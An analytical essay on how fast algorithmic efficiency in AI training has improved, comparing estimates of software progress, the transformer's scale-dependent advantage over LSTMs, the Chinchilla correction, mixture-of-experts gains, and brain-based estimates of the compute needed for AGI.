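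On this accounting, 4-fold a year is hard to believe, because it would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects that some of Amodei's multipliers are double-counted. For example, a company might buy more chips, find that communication problems cut the useful share of their capacity from 60% to 40%, and have engineers restore it to 60%. The company might record a 1.5-fold software gain, but a forecaster who had already counted the new chips at the usual 60% would count the same improvement twice by including that gain. Readers objected that Amodei was describing 2025, not the whole period. Byrnes accepted the correction, but he doubts that progress is much faster now than in 2020, when easier improvements were available.

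Some readers objected to the tenfold estimate. One listed fifteen techniques in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the experiments behind Byrnes's figure did not test, and estimated that one of them, the Muon optimizer, gives about a twofold gain on its own. Hans Gundlach, who led those experiments, replied that they covered progress only up to 2023. Byrnes originally estimated 3- to 5-fold and raised this to tenfold partly because of such comments. Another reader noted that the experiments used very small models and could have missed gains that appear only in large ones.

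Another objection concerns the last category, and it seems right. If a small model with reasoning training matches a larger one without it, that is a saving in training compute by the usual definition. Epoch AI estimated that gain at close to tenfold for early reasoning models, so the total gain since 2018 might be closer to 100-fold than to 10-fold on tasks where reasoning helps, if the two gains don't overlap much.

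Readers also questioned whether distillation can keep producing savings. One argued that its invention should give a single jump, after which small models improve only in step with large ones. Byrnes answered that a better teacher allows a smaller student. If a student distilled from an older model needs 100 billion parameters to reach some score, one distilled from a stronger successor might need 40 billion. By that argument, the compute needed to reach a given score keeps falling, but only while somebody keeps training stronger teachers.

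### Checking the numbers on GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, that comes to about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a compact training program, can now train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests in three hours on eight H100 chips, for $73. The cost has fallen by a factor of nearly 600 in seven years, or by half every nine months.

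Byrnes suggests a breakdown that would fit:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Cost remaining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 in 2019 | – | $43,000 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | $7,200 |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 | $1,400 |
| Tuning for the hardware | 2.5 | $570 |
| Better data | 8 | $72 |

The hardware factor is about 6, because FLOP per dollar improved 30% a year for seven years (1.3^7 ≈ 6). Excluding hardware leaves a 100-fold saving, or 1.9-fold a year. If the data factor is also excluded, the saving is 12.5-fold, or about 1.4-fold a year.

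Byrnes chose the other factors to be plausible and to multiply to the right total, so this shows only that his account is possible. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach compares the rental price and peak speed of the two chips and finds that hardware had already improved about 11-fold by 2024. If that figure replaces the hardware factor of 6, the other factors have to multiply to about 55 instead of 100.

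Gundlach also doubts that data deserves so much credit. In an earlier replication, Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark with under 30 billion tokens, against perhaps 100 billion for the original, a 3- to 4-fold gain. Some of this gain came from avoiding wasteful repetition, because OpenAI had probably trained on the same text ten times or more. Gundlach guesses that better text, at a fixed quantity, was worth a 2- to 4-fold gain. He is more willing to credit data for gains on specialized tests such as FrontierMath, where developers can collect material similar to the test questions.

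His main evidence is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. The text and approximate model size are fixed, and every record comes with its code and training time, so this estimate needs far less guesswork than the others. Together, the winning entries have cut training time about 30-fold. Almost all of that gain came from using fewer FLOP, and running the chips more efficiently added only about 10%.

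The annual rate implied by this gain depends on the start date. Counting from 2024, when the contest began, gives more than fivefold a year. But the starting recipe resembled GPT-2's, and contestants could use anything published since, so Gundlach spreads the gain over 2019 to 2026 and gets 1.6-fold a year. Allowing another factor of ten for better data and better use of it raises the rate to about 2.2-fold. The contest's founder acknowledges that some of the tricks are specific to tiny models. The contest also can't measure improvements that help only at large scale, or any that come from post-training.

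Those omissions may explain why Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's essay, is so much higher. Counting all training, he estimates that software progress is around 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. At that rate, efficiency would have risen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that algorithms alone explain this, since the two models aren't that different in design. He thinks better data and growing scale account for much of the gain, but isn't sure that even these explain all of it.

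### Why cheap imitation doesn't make the first AGI cheap

The relevant rate for the scale of the first AGI is how quickly better methods let a leading developer get further with the same compute. Measuring this directly would mean training a very large model with old methods, which nobody is going to pay for. The evidence here is compatible with anything from about 2-fold to 10-fold a year. This range excludes the 60-fold estimate because that estimate describes developers catching up to the frontier.

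Developers who set out to match an existing model know that the goal is reachable, and often roughly how the leader reached it. They can also use distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of an existing teacher model. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT for about 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting counts only the student's own training. If a teacher took 10^28 FLOP and a student took 3% of that, the database would list the student at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, although training both took 1.03 × 10^28. The developer of the first AGI would have no teacher at that level to distill from.

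Leading developers still get some of this advantage, because they use their existing models to write training data and help with research. Scher sees no good reason to leave that help out of the count. But copying a weaker model's answers doesn't by itself produce a stronger model. The training process has to add information the weaker model lacked, for example by using a program to check which answers are right.

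Suppose the first AGI takes 10^28 FLOP and the compute needed to match it then falls 20-fold a year, as Scher estimates. The first developer would still need the full 10^28, but a follower would need 5 × 10^26 FLOP after one year and 2.5 × 10^25 after two, which is less than the leading developers already use. With Scher's 80% interval, the one-year figure could range from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^27.

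The catch-up rate is the right one for a government that wants to know how long a dangerous model will stay out of reach of small groups. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on restraining advanced AI, cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year when it argues that limits on training compute would have to keep falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold, citing a 2024 study. Imitators could arrive much sooner than a regulator relying on the lower range expected. But a forecaster who applied the 60-fold rate to the first AGI would greatly underestimate how much compute it needs.

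## Does a new architecture save more at larger scale?

The move from LSTMs to transformers is the closest precedent for a new paradigm. The best measurements suggest that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, so a successor would be much harder to judge from small tests.

### How the two designs read text

An LSTM's memory is a fixed-length list of numbers, and learned gates control how much of it changes at each token. By page ten, anything the model still retains from page one must fit in that list. A transformer instead keeps a separate record of every token and draws on those records through a mechanism called attention.

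The difference also affects how fast the models train. An LSTM needs 1,000 steps, one after another, to process 1,000 tokens, because each step starts from the memory the previous one left. A transformer processes all the tokens at once. But attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* attributes to this overhead earlier findings that LSTMs are more efficient than transformers at small sizes.

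### The transformer's growing advantage

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters on web text, and tuned the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) across the sizes. They also built a "retro" transformer by reversing four refinements made since 2017.

The retro and modern transformers improved at nearly the same rate as compute grew, so the refinements shifted the curve without making it steeper. Most refinements gave little gain, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference. But rescaling the network's internal numbers before each attention step instead of after it gave a 1.87-fold gain, and a better optimizer gave 1.67-fold. Forethought points out that the gains from the changes between retro and modern should have multiplied to 3.5-fold, but together the changes gave only 1.3-fold.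 The 1.3 figure is fairly rough, since it comes from fitted curves and individual training runs put it at 2.7.

The LSTM and the transformer, by contrast, had different slopes. At a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues have revised these figures since they first published them, and both sets are in circulation:

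| Gain over the LSTM | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, at the higher loss | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Transformer, at the lower loss | 26 | 29 |
| Transformer, extrapolated to the compute of 2017 | 91 | 77 |
| All improvements together, extrapolated to 2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |

Results from 2017 offer a rough check on the third row. In English-to-German translation, the best earlier system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and the basic transformer did slightly better with 3.3 × 10^18, a 23-fold saving. In English-to-French, a larger transformer matched a system that took about 50 times as much compute to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* uses these comparisons to put the transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold. But both earlier systems combined several convolutional networks rather than using LSTMs, and translation isn't general text prediction, so the comparison suggests only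 that the extrapolation to 2017 is of a plausible size, perhaps somewhat high.

### Why different exponents make the gain grow

Write the two scaling laws with the same floor E:

LSTM: L − E = A·C^(−a)

transformer: L − E = B·C^(−b)

To find the gain, set the losses equal and solve for the LSTM's compute. If the transformer uses compute C, the LSTM needs (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a) to match it. Dividing by C gives

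gain = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If a and b are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant. If b is larger, the gain grows as a power of compute. In the revised fits, a is 0.067 and b is 0.093, so the power is 0.093/0.067 − 1 ≈ 0.39, and every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.5.

One can also estimate the power without the fitted exponents. From the first version, Forethought reads gains of about 6 at 10^15 FLOP and 28 at 10^17. That gives

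log(28/6) / log(100) ≈ 0.33

or about one third. The difference between 0.33 and 0.39 looks minor, but it becomes important over long distances. Suppose that the gain at 10^17 had been 20 or 40 instead of 28, which is an error of about 40% either way:

| Gain measured at 10^17 FLOP | Implied power | Gain at 10^22 FLOP | Gain at 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.26 | 400 | 8,000 |
| 28 | 0.33 | 1,300 | 62,000 |
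| 40 | 0.41 | 4,600 | 530,000 |

The measurements span two orders of magnitude, and 10^27 is ten orders of magnitude beyond them. Even if both lines stay straight, a modest error at the edge of the data becomes an eightfold error at the size of today's largest runs.

The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which takes roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The first version's compute level for 2023 is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 65,000 times more. Gundlach and colleagues report that changing their assumptions moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860.

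The researchers also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. The field spent years learning how to scale transformers, but they found very little research on scaling LSTMs. Turning off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, getting the same improvement from scale would take roughly eight times the compute, which is about as much as the transformer's whole advantage at the smaller end. The researchers left dropout off in the comparison, but nobody knows whether changing another setting would help as much.

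### The correction that came late

The other change whose value grew with scale was a new rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on bigger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens only as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed with Chinchilla that parameters and tokens should grow about equally.

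To price the mistake, Gundlach and colleagues took Hoffmann's formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

They put Kaplan's division into it and calculated how much compute a well-balanced run would need for the same loss. Their formula gives these savings:

| Size of the run | Saving from better balance |
|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 2.6-fold |
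| 10^19 FLOP | None |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.4-fold |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18-fold |

This example shows that small tests can mislead. Someone who compared the two recipes at 10^16 and 10^19 FLOP would have seen the difference vanish and might have concluded that the choice between them didn't matter for large models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the correction took until 2022 partly because the mistake did little harm before then, and partly because exposing it required a series of very large runs.

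The 18-fold figure probably exaggerates what developers saved in practice. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the saving at 1.75-fold for models the size of GPT-2 and 4-fold for Google's PaLM, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Under Kaplan's rule, as Gundlach and colleagues write it, PaLM would have had more than two trillion parameters, but it had 540 billion. With PaLM's actual size and training data, the loss formula above gives a saving of a little under 4-fold, close to Ho's estimate.

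### How much two changes explain

In the revised accounting for 2023, moving from LSTMs to transformers with Kaplan's proportions gave a 352-fold gain, and the Chinchilla correction gave another 3.7-fold. Together they multiply to about 1,300-fold, and all the other improvements supply the remaining factor of 2.6 in the total of 3,360-fold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of progress to the two changes by dividing up the logarithm of the gain, which is sensible because the factors multiply. The first version of the accounting ran to 2025 and found a total gain of 21,400-fold, with 91% from the same two changes.

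People who train small models don't get most of this gain. Forethought calculates that if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, and mostly from the transformer. The first version of the paper gives only 20-fold at 10^18 FLOP. The discrepancy may come partly from whether the LSTM's or the transformer's compute is held fixed. An LSTM trained with 10^18 FLOP is only as good as a transformer trained with a few times 10^16 FLOP, and the transformer's advantage is smaller at that scale.

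A single discovery can look like years of steady progress if its advantage grows with scale. Byrnes imagines developers who switch to transformers in 2018 and then change nothing except the size of their models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025, the usual method of measuring progress would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years.

### The dispute over mixture-of-experts models

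In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Most of the remaining factor of 2.6 in Gundlach's accounting is a constant 2-fold gain assigned to this design. The researchers took that figure from earlier papers because such models are hard to test at small sizes.

Other estimates are much higher. Forethought cites one paper that finds a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that finds a 20-fold gain at 10^20, and in both the gain keeps rising with compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* gives 7- to 11-fold. The 7 comes from comparing two models that did the same amount of arithmetic per token. The 11 is the ratio of the chip-hours Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B to those DeepSeek used for V3, which differ in many other ways.

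A comment under *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a plausible reason for the low estimates. A mixture-of-experts model needs more training text for each parameter it uses on a token, so researchers who train both it and an ordinary transformer with the ratio of text to parameters that suits the transformer will miss much of the benefit. By the commenter's reading of one set of experiments, a model that uses 1/8 of its experts gives a 3-fold gain but needs 3 times as many tokens per active parameter, and a model that uses 1/32 gives a 6-fold gain but needs 6 times as many.

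If the gain at the 2023 level were 7-fold instead of 2-fold, Gundlach's total would rise from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, and improvements that grow with scale would account for about 97% of it. On this evidence, a constant 2-fold gain is probably too low. But the two papers disagree by a factor of three, and the higher figure is at a hundredth of the compute, so they aren't enough to determine the right curve.

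### Do small tests reveal which improvements will grow?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* addresses this question directly by sorting improvements into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large training runs, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at any size. Its experiments trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters and measured how many training steps each improvement saved.

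They tested two changes to attention from the first group. Multi-query attention saves memory by having parts of the attention mechanism share stored information. With sparse attention, each token uses information from only some of the earlier tokens. From the second group, they combined layer normalization, a better encoding of word order and FlashAttention.

| Improvement | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
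|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Three "compute-independent" changes combined | 3.5 | 1.8 |

A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient. The first two rows fit the theory, since both changes hurt efficiency in the smaller model and had little effect in the larger one. The third row fits less well, because its gain was supposed to be independent of compute but fell by half.

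The experiment is too small to be strong evidence. It tested only two sizes, barely a factor of two apart, and each run lasted a twelfth of the usual training. The results are also inconsistent. In the larger model, both attention changes ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which should have produced a gain above 1 by the team's own definition. Multi-query attention is also an odd test case because its main benefit is faster answers. In its original paper, it made one step of text generation about 12 times faster.

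Josephson (2025) helped carry out this work and argues from it, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. He attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to compute-dependent advances. Tom Davidson has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organizations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of top chips.

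Gundlach's results fit Davidson's side better than one might expect. The transformer was already 6 to 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at around 10^15 FLOP, which is about a second's work for one modern AI chip at full speed. Even the retro version was nearly 5 times as efficient in the first set of results. The transformer was far more valuable in large runs, but small runs were enough to show that it was better.

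### What a successor might look like

Suppose a successor beat the transformer by the margins by which the transformer beat the LSTM: 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP, growing with the one-third power of compute. In the invented example where AGI needs 10^29 FLOP by present methods, the successor's requirement C satisfies

C × 6 × (C/10^15)^(1/3) = 10^29

which gives about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the largest run so far. With the other two powers in the extrapolation table, the answer ranges from 2 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. A laboratory that measured a 28-fold gain at 10^17 and treated it as constant would expect to need 3.6 × 10^27, several times the largest run. All of this assumes that straight lines fitted to tiny models hold for another seven or eight orders of magnitude.

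A successor might instead be worse than the transformer at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility, which would mean that limits on compute also limit what researchers can discover. Forethought describes a series of pools of ideas, each of which opens only when training runs reach a certain size. Once a pool opens, its ideas are easy to notice. For example, someone who had known only LSTMs and built a clumsy transformer today might get a 100-fold improvement instead of a 1,000-fold one, and would still notice it.

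Tests at several sizes could identify many such methods early. Suppose a successor is three times worse than the transformer at 10^17 FLOP, but its gain grows as the same one-third power of compute. Its gain would be 0.7 at 10^18, 1.5 at 10^19, 3.3 at 10^20 and 7 at 10^21. Because the gain more than doubles at each step, the trend would be clear before the method was ahead. Together, these runs would take about a millionth of the compute of one run at 10^27, where the gain would be 700-fold if the trend held. The researchers would have to retune both methods at every size, because poor tuning of the baseline can look like a difference in slope.

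Such a series of tests can still mislead. The Chinchilla correction would have seemed to give no benefit at 10^19 FLOP. Methods such as reinforcement learning, which need the base model to succeed some of the time, may also show no benefit until the model is good enough. These tests also usually measure loss, which may not reflect the skills that matter for AGI.

They don't help with a method that nobody has thought of. In the discussion under *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, one commenter took the paper as evidence that better software without more hardware would bring only slow progress. Another drew the opposite lesson, that if two changes produced 91% of the gains, nobody can say what a third would do. Both are generalizing from two cases. The transformer's history shows that a new architecture can become more valuable with scale, but not that every good architecture needs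 scale. Byrnes expects a future paradigm that could get from a blank network to AGI with very little compute. Such a method would be better at every size, and it would be unused only because no one had found it.

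## What does the human brain show about how little compute could suffice?

One can estimate how much scale AGI needs from the human brain rather than by extrapolating from language models with scaling laws. The brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from a few decades of experience. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes treats it as an existence proof for the new paradigm he expects, which would need little compute. On his account, the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is roughly a single learning algorithm, repeated about 100 million times, that starts out random. The genome that specifies it is small, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with it. Byrnes concludes that a far better learning algorithm than today's must exist, though nobody knows how it works.

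### The compute in a lifetime of learning

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the brain's computing power. In his main method, the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), each synapse passes 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and reproducing the effect of one signal takes perhaps 1 to 100 FLOP, which multiplies out to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists a wider range of published estimates, from 10^12 to 10^28.

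A person lives through about 10^9 seconds by the age of 32, so the central figure gives

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The largest training run so far, GPT-6 Astra's, used roughly 900 times the 10^24 FLOP estimated for a human lifetime. Even at the top of Carlsmith's main range, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, about a ninth of Astra's total. Lee (December 2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs in a month. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP per run, that site could do the 10^24 FLOP of a lifetime in about an hour and a half, if the work divided neatly among its chips.

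Carlsmith estimates only the compute needed to perform the brain's tasks, given enough memory and the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. Multiplying his estimate by the length of a lifetime also assumes that a machine could learn from experience as quickly as a person does, and most of the dispute is about that assumption.

### Cotra's lifetime anchor

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) used the lifetime figure as one of six ways to estimate the training compute for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3% to 30% a year. She raised the median a thousandfold, to about 10^27 FLOP, and still gave this anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. She put more trust in the anchors that extrapolated from neural networks, which gave estimates between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP.

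Part of her case for the thousandfold increase was that existing systems learned slowly. By her count, GPT-3 had trained on about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language that a machine would have to learn. Human artifacts also tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as their natural counterparts.

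Her other objection was economic. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If a few hundred times that much could produce transformative AI, some rich company would surely have built it already. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and discounted values up to 10^27 FLOP.

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes argues that no company can buy a training run for an algorithm nobody has discovered. If the brain's algorithm is fundamentally different from deep learning, GPT-3's data needs are irrelevant. He also thinks Cotra counted the inefficiency of machines twice. Simulating a brain at 10^15 FLOP per second might take 200 kilowatts, which is already 10,000 times what the brain uses. Multiplying by another 1,000 because artifacts are generally worse than nature would bring that to 200 megawatts, which is absurd. He thinks it is at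 least plausible that training would cost less than $10 million.

The reply about markets seems right, but it means that no failure of present methods could count against his estimate. The double-counting objection is only partly right. Carlsmith's figure already converts the brain's operations into a chip's, but it doesn't allow for a machine needing more experience than a person. Cotra's factor of 1,000 partly accounted for that.

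GPT-6 Astra has now used about as much compute as Cotra's lifetime median, with better methods than she assumed. If Astra isn't transformative, that is evidence against the low-compute half of her distribution, at least for language models. It doesn't bear on Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm. The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that her forecast went wrong mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI's figure was 3.

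### Could one gaming card be enough?

Byrnes makes a stronger claim in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gives a 75% probability that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 graphics card could run AGI at human speed. He sets a high bar for AGI, which must do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, but he allows about three years of tuning after the method becomes widely known.

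Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count and uses the low-end figures for both the number of synapses (10^14) and the computation per signal (1 FLOP), which gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second. He would then cut the figure by perhaps another factor of 100, because a programmer who understood the algorithm could write it directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. In a real example, a near-perfect software copy of the Super Nintendo needed a 3-gigahertz PC, while rougher copies that played the same games ran on 25-megahertz machines. Byrnes admits that he gives no justification for the factor of 100, and he keeps 10^14 FLOP per second as a cautious upper limit. The RTX 4090 is slightly below that limit, at 8.3 × 10^13.

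Memory is the weaker part of the case. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of learned information, which would fit on the card. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. An amount near that limit would not fit. If researchers have to estimate memory from the number of synapses, the requirement could be 10 to 100 terabytes. Byrnes lists this among his doubts, along with the possibility that researchers will miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force.

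All of this concerns running an AGI. For training, he points out that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times the compute the brain uses in one year of work. By 2025 he guessed that roughly one gaming card would be enough to train human-level AI from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute developers used on language models in 2022. His comparison is GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his guess comes to about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fiftieth of the lifetime figure.

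A single card running at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second would take nearly eight years to perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100 chips instead, which could finish in about three weeks at full speed. Many university groups could afford that, though the first working version might cost much more.

### Why one brain gives 10^24 or 2 × 10^29

Now suppose a developer builds a language model with one parameter for every synapse. Take 300 trillion synapses, a fairly high count, and a mixture-of-experts design that uses 1 in 32 of its parameters for each token, or about 9.4 trillion. Experiments for Meta's Llama 3 suggested roughly 40 training tokens per parameter for an ordinary model. A design this sparse needs perhaps six times as many per active parameter, and its greater size might add half again, which makes about 350. Then

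training tokens = 350 × 9.4 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^15

training compute = 6 × 9.4 × 10^12 × 3.3 × 10^15 ≈ 2 × 10^29 FLOP

This is about 200 times the largest run so far and 200,000 times the lifetime figure. The synapse count matters a lot because it affects both the model's size and the data. With the 100 trillion synapses that Byrnes prefers, the estimate would be about 2 × 10^28.

The factor of 200,000 comes from converting tokens into time. Cotra's comparison for GPT-3 treats three tokens as about one second of human reading.

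| | FLOP per second of experience | Seconds of experience | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, central estimate | 10^15 | 10^9 | 10^24 |
| Language model with a parameter per synapse | 1.7 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^29 |

The model does less arithmetic per second of experience than the brain. Its training takes more arithmetic in total only because it covers far more experience, about 35 million years compared with 30 years for a person.

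Byrnes says he relies more on estimates of how much computing the brain does than on sample efficiency when he predicts low compute. That makes sense for running an AGI, but it can't be the whole argument for training one, because the two rows of the table show fairly similar compute per second. The gaming-card claim also needs an algorithm that learns in decades what a language model would take geological time to learn.

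### How much experience does a person really use?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many.

Patel doubts that developers have narrowed it much in recent years. He thinks models have improved mainly because of more and better data. He includes reinforcement learning in this because it turns compute into data. Companies also pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill, even polishing Word files. As evidence, he says open models catch up with closed ones in about four months. Competitors can copy data through distillation, but they can't easily copy training tricks, so catching up should be harder if the tricks were responsible for most of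 the improvement.

That is decent circumstantial evidence, but methods have improved too. Much of the 30-fold speedup in the NanoGPT contest must have come from learning more per token, because the text was fixed. Still, that speedup is much smaller than the gap Patel describes.

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a LessWrong essay from June 2026, argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours already has some 16 years of experience with moving objects. When Dubey and colleagues disguised the familiar features of a simple video game, such as ladders and keys, in a 2018 experiment, the time people took to finish it rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Self-driving systems also have to run on the car's own computer. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion compressed parameters, thousands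 of times fewer than the brain has synapses.

In the discussion under the essay, Byrnes accepts that the driving comparison is unfair as usually stated. He proposes giving any known general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a car. If the result could drive like a person, he says, somebody would have done it already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla are doing. The essay's author replied that there was a 60% chance a much larger version of an existing game-playing method could do it with about two years of varied driving experience. Nobody has tried, partly because the model would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current hardware.

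The essay's other large correction is for the senses, since a child takes in far more than words. It estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 2.4 × 10^15 bits, some 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. Patel's figure for all the senses together is much lower, tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, because he counts what a model would plausibly need to process rather than the raw signal. But he and Byrnes both raise a good objection to any such figure, which is that people born blind, and even people who are both deaf and blind, have the same general intelligence as everyone else. If vision supplied most of the data that matters, lacking it should do far more damage.

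### Does the brain learn quickly because it is big?

Larger models need less data to reach a given loss. The essay puts the brain at about 150 trillion synapses, 15 times the rumored size of one of the largest models. On this view, the brain is a huge network that evolution had to train on very little data, because human lives are short. Carl Shulman has made a similar argument, which Byrnes thinks is part of the explanation but probably not most of it.

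Hoffmann's loss formula shows how far size can go. It adds a parameter term to a data term, and the data term is inversely proportional to the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.28. In a model with the best balance of size and data, the parameter term is about 0.82 times the data term. Making the model infinitely large removes the parameter term altogether, so the data term can grow 1.82-fold without raising the loss. The data requirement then falls by a factor of

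1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel makes the same calculation and rounds the result to ten. A tenfold reduction is useful, but it would still leave a gap of 5,000-fold or more, down from 50,000-fold or more.

The formula can also be applied to a lifetime of words. With 150 trillion parameters and 200 million tokens, it predicts a loss of about 3.6. That is roughly what a 70-million-parameter model, smaller than the smallest GPT-2, would reach with an amount of training data suited to its size. The calculation extrapolates far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula. Loss is also a poor measure of people, who are worse than 2022 language models at predicting the next token but better at many other things. Still, if the brain were simply a very large transformer trained on little data, we would expect it to be much less capable than it is.

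Size might help more with a different training recipe. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) proposes training enormous models on small, carefully filtered datasets, with very large adjustments at each step. Gwern suggests that such a model would perform badly until late in training, then start to generalize in a humanlike way. Testing this would mean training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps. He rates the idea "unlikely", but if it worked, it would save both data and compute.

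### Did evolution do the pretraining?

Perhaps evolution had already done most of the brain's training, and counting only one lifetime's computation leaves that out. Cotra estimated that all animal nervous systems since the first neurons have performed 10^41 FLOP in total. She multiplied 10^16 seconds by about 10^25 FLOP per second, most of it in creatures as simple as tiny worms. The total is about 10^17 times the 10^24 FLOP for one person's lifetime.

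Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained model. He puts it at about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes. Evolution could have supplied a good design, settings and goals for learning, but hardly the learned knowledge itself. He adds that even a fully trained language model needs a great deal of data for each new skill, whereas an educated adult can learn another programming language without extensive instruction.

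The size of the genome limits how much information evolution could pass on, but not how much search it took to find that information. A few megabytes of instructions can take an enormous amount of compute to discover and almost none to copy. If the brain's advantage lies in such instructions, evolution's 10^41 FLOP counts as research compute, and the training run that follows could still need little. Byrnes expects that a small team could work out the necessary settings by trial and error. The essay is less optimistic about the inborn drives that steer human learning. Curiosity may be simple enough to rediscover, but other drives might take considerable compute to recreate.

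### Does learning from less data save compute?

Developers had little reason to use less text while it was plentiful, so some reductions may be easy. The essay collects several recent results that affect compute in different ways.

| Method | Measured gain | Effect on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same text up to four times | Almost as good as four times as much new text | None, since every pass costs the same |
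| Training first on artificial grid patterns (2026) | Training converges 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast | A saving |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining (2025) | Up to about 60% of the benefit of 20 times as much unique text | Extra compute to write the new text |
| Planning with a learned model of a game (2024) | Above the human average after two hours of play | Much more compute per second of play |

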